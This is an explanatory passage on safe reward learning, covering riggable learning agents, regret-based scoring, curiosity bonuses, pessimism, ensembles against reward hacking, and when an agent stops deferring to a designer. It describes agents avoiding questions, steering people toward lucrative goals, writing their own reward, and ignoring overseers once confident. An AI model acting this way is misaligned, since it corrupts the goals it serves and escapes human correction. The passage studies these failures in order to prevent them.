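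Armstrong and colleagues tested learning agents on a small grid containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking them. It continued to treat the two careers as equally likely to be right and took the money, for an estimated reward of 4.9. Its true reward was −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have given it 0.9.

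Scoring by regret changes these incentives. The table shows the grid rescored by regret, measured from the best possible result under each career. Armstrong and colleagues do not make this calculation. In this version, the mother says "banker", the father says "doctor", and the father is closer.

| Plan | Value by reward | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Take the money without asking | 4.9 | 0.5 |
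| Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| Ask the father, then take the stethoscope | 0.7 | 0.2 |

An agent that maximises reward asks the mother because she will give it the more lucrative goal. An agent that minimises regret has no such incentive, since doing the right thing perfectly has zero regret under either career. But it asks the father because he is closer, so it still chooses its goal for reasons unrelated to which career is right. If both parents would say "doctor", this agent asks the father and gets the stethoscope, which is better than refusing to ask.

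The improvement depends on measuring regret relative to the best achievable result. If zero regret instead means reaching a fixed target, the agent can reach the target for some goals but not for others, which gives it a reason to steer the person towards a goal whose target it can reach.

Armstrong and colleagues propose fixing this by basing the goal on what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour, it has a reason to write the reward itself. Telling it to maximise what the person would have written if nobody had turned it on removes that reason, because interfering with the envelope can't change what they would have written. The agent still has to work out what that is, and the developer has to specify the default in advance. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning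 process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### An information bonus without answers

The power-grid program's full rule includes a bonus for outcomes whose regret the program can't yet predict. The bonus helped in the first grid experiment, where the simulated designer judged every pair, so trying an uncertain design that turned out badly used only one simulation and improved the regret model.

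Now suppose a company uses the same rule to build real grids, and nobody judges the results. The rule has to choose between two pairs of designs. In the familiar pair, the better design has a predicted regret of 1.0, and a comparison would provide 0.05 units of information. In the unfamiliar pair, the figures are 1.5 and 0.60. If both terms have equal weight and the pairs are otherwise alike, the scores are

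familiar pair: 0.05 − 1.0 = −0.95

unfamiliar pair: 0.60 − 1.5 = −0.90

The rule chooses the unfamiliar pair. If a designer answers, the choice adds 0.5 of predicted regret but provides information that can improve later choices. Without an answer, the extra regret brings no benefit and the uncertainty doesn't fall, so the rule can make the same choice again and again.

One answer to a comparison provides at most one bit of information, or about 0.69 nats. If information and regret are weighted equally, the bonus for learning about g can therefore offset at most 0.69 of extra predicted regret. The true regret of the unfamiliar design could still be 10, because predictions are least reliable where the regret model is uncertain.

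A correct calculation would set the bonus to zero once no answer was coming, but a formula based on the assumption that one will come could keep it above zero. An adaptive weight might not fix this. Li and colleagues propose a curiosity weight, meaning a weight on information, that falls as uncertainty falls, though they used fixed weights when the preference was unknown. If a developer applied the adaptive version to the regret model and the answers stopped with half the initial uncertainty left, the part of the weight that responds to uncertainty would stay at half its starting value.

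Switching the bonus off from the start would cause a different problem. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) warns that too little curiosity leads to short-sighted choices and insufficient learning, while too much harms task performance. The grid program needed the bonus while it was learning but should drop it before choosing a design that nobody will check.

The other dangers affect the program's rule less directly. Its regret term uses posterior means, so it corrects for lucky estimates if the model is right. It also looks only one round ahead and assumes that the person's goal is fixed, so it doesn't plan to change their preferences. A system that learned from experience which questions caused the largest changes in its beliefs might still come to favour questions that influenced people. Li and colleagues' experiments couldn't reveal this, because they used a formula in place of a person,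 and questions can't change a formula.

### Pessimism, ensembles and staying close

An agent that acts without supervision can use uncertainty as a penalty instead of a bonus. Suppose one plan has a predicted regret of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and another has a predicted regret of 1 with a standard deviation of 2. Adding one standard deviation to each gives 2.3 and 3, so a pessimistic agent chooses the first plan. This penalty would have ruled out the failing grid if the model's uncertainty estimates had reflected how little data it had on such grids.

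But if the posterior is correct and the aim is to minimise average regret, the second plan is better. Pessimism therefore protects against errors in the model, or against losses that the regret scale understates. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which a policy trained on the most likely reward can fail, while a pessimistic version succeeds if the data cover the relevant behaviour. Pessimism can't help when the model is wrong but its uncertainty is low, because the penalty is then close to zero.

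Developers of large neural networks often estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of models trained separately. In the example with 100 plans, averaging five models with independent errors would cut the expected disappointment from 2.5 to 1.1. But if the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.8, it would fall only to 2.3. High correlations are plausible when all the models learn from the same answers and use the same preference formula. Aouad and colleagues report that ensembles can reduce the harm from over-optimisation. The title of one paper they cite says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

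An agent can stay near known behaviour even if its model can't recognise its own errors. Best-of-n sampling can't make any response more than n times as common as before, so a small n limits both the agent's exposure to rare errors and how much it can improve. If the best grid design appears once in 1,000 samples, best-of-2 will choose it at most twice in 1,000.

A limit on average KL divergence gives weaker protection. An agent could raise the probability of a disastrous response from one in a million to one in a hundred while adding only about 0.08 to the divergence, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. It didn't produce a higher gold reward at a given distance from the original model, although they caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

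### Continued questions and deference

An agent that keeps asking questions can correct its model of the goal in the situations that optimisation leads it to. ReQueST let users correct overly high ratings before the agent acted on them, and the grid program could likewise show the designer its highest-rated grid before building it. This works only if the designer can recognise a bad grid from the results they see. It also gives the agent repeated chances to influence the designer.

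An agent may have its own reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell shows that uncertainty about what a person values creates an incentive to seek their supervision. Suppose a grid plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 4 more than leaving the grid alone, and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 10 less. Building it immediately has an expected value of

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2

If a designer reliably rejects the plan when it is bad, asking first raises the agent's expected value by 2, to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

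The incentive to ask shrinks as the agent becomes more confident in its plan. If the chance of a bad plan falls to 1 per cent, asking is worth only 0.1, and if it falls to zero, asking is worth nothing. The agent stops deferring sooner if the designer makes mistakes. If the designer gives the wrong verdict 10 per cent of the time, the agent expects to do better by ignoring them once the chance of a bad plan is below about 4 per cent.

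This isn't a flaw if the agent's confidence is justified. An assistant that checked every harmless decision would waste people's time, and Hadfield-Menell points out that a robot can't outperform a person unless it sometimes departs from their orders. But a wrong preference formula can produce the same confidence. An agent that pools the town's answers may become almost certain that plan A is better, and stop asking just when the minority's objection would matter most. Hadfield-Menell also shows that a robot whose preference model omits something people care about can keep taking suboptimal actions indefinitely.

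The agent could always assign some probability to its whole preference model being wrong, so that asking never becomes worthless. The developer would have to choose that probability, and comparisons alone may provide little evidence for what it should be. A simpler safeguard is to require the designer's approval for every grid, however confident the agent is. The developer would have to enforce this rule from outside the agent, because a confident agent would treat seeking approval as only a drawback.
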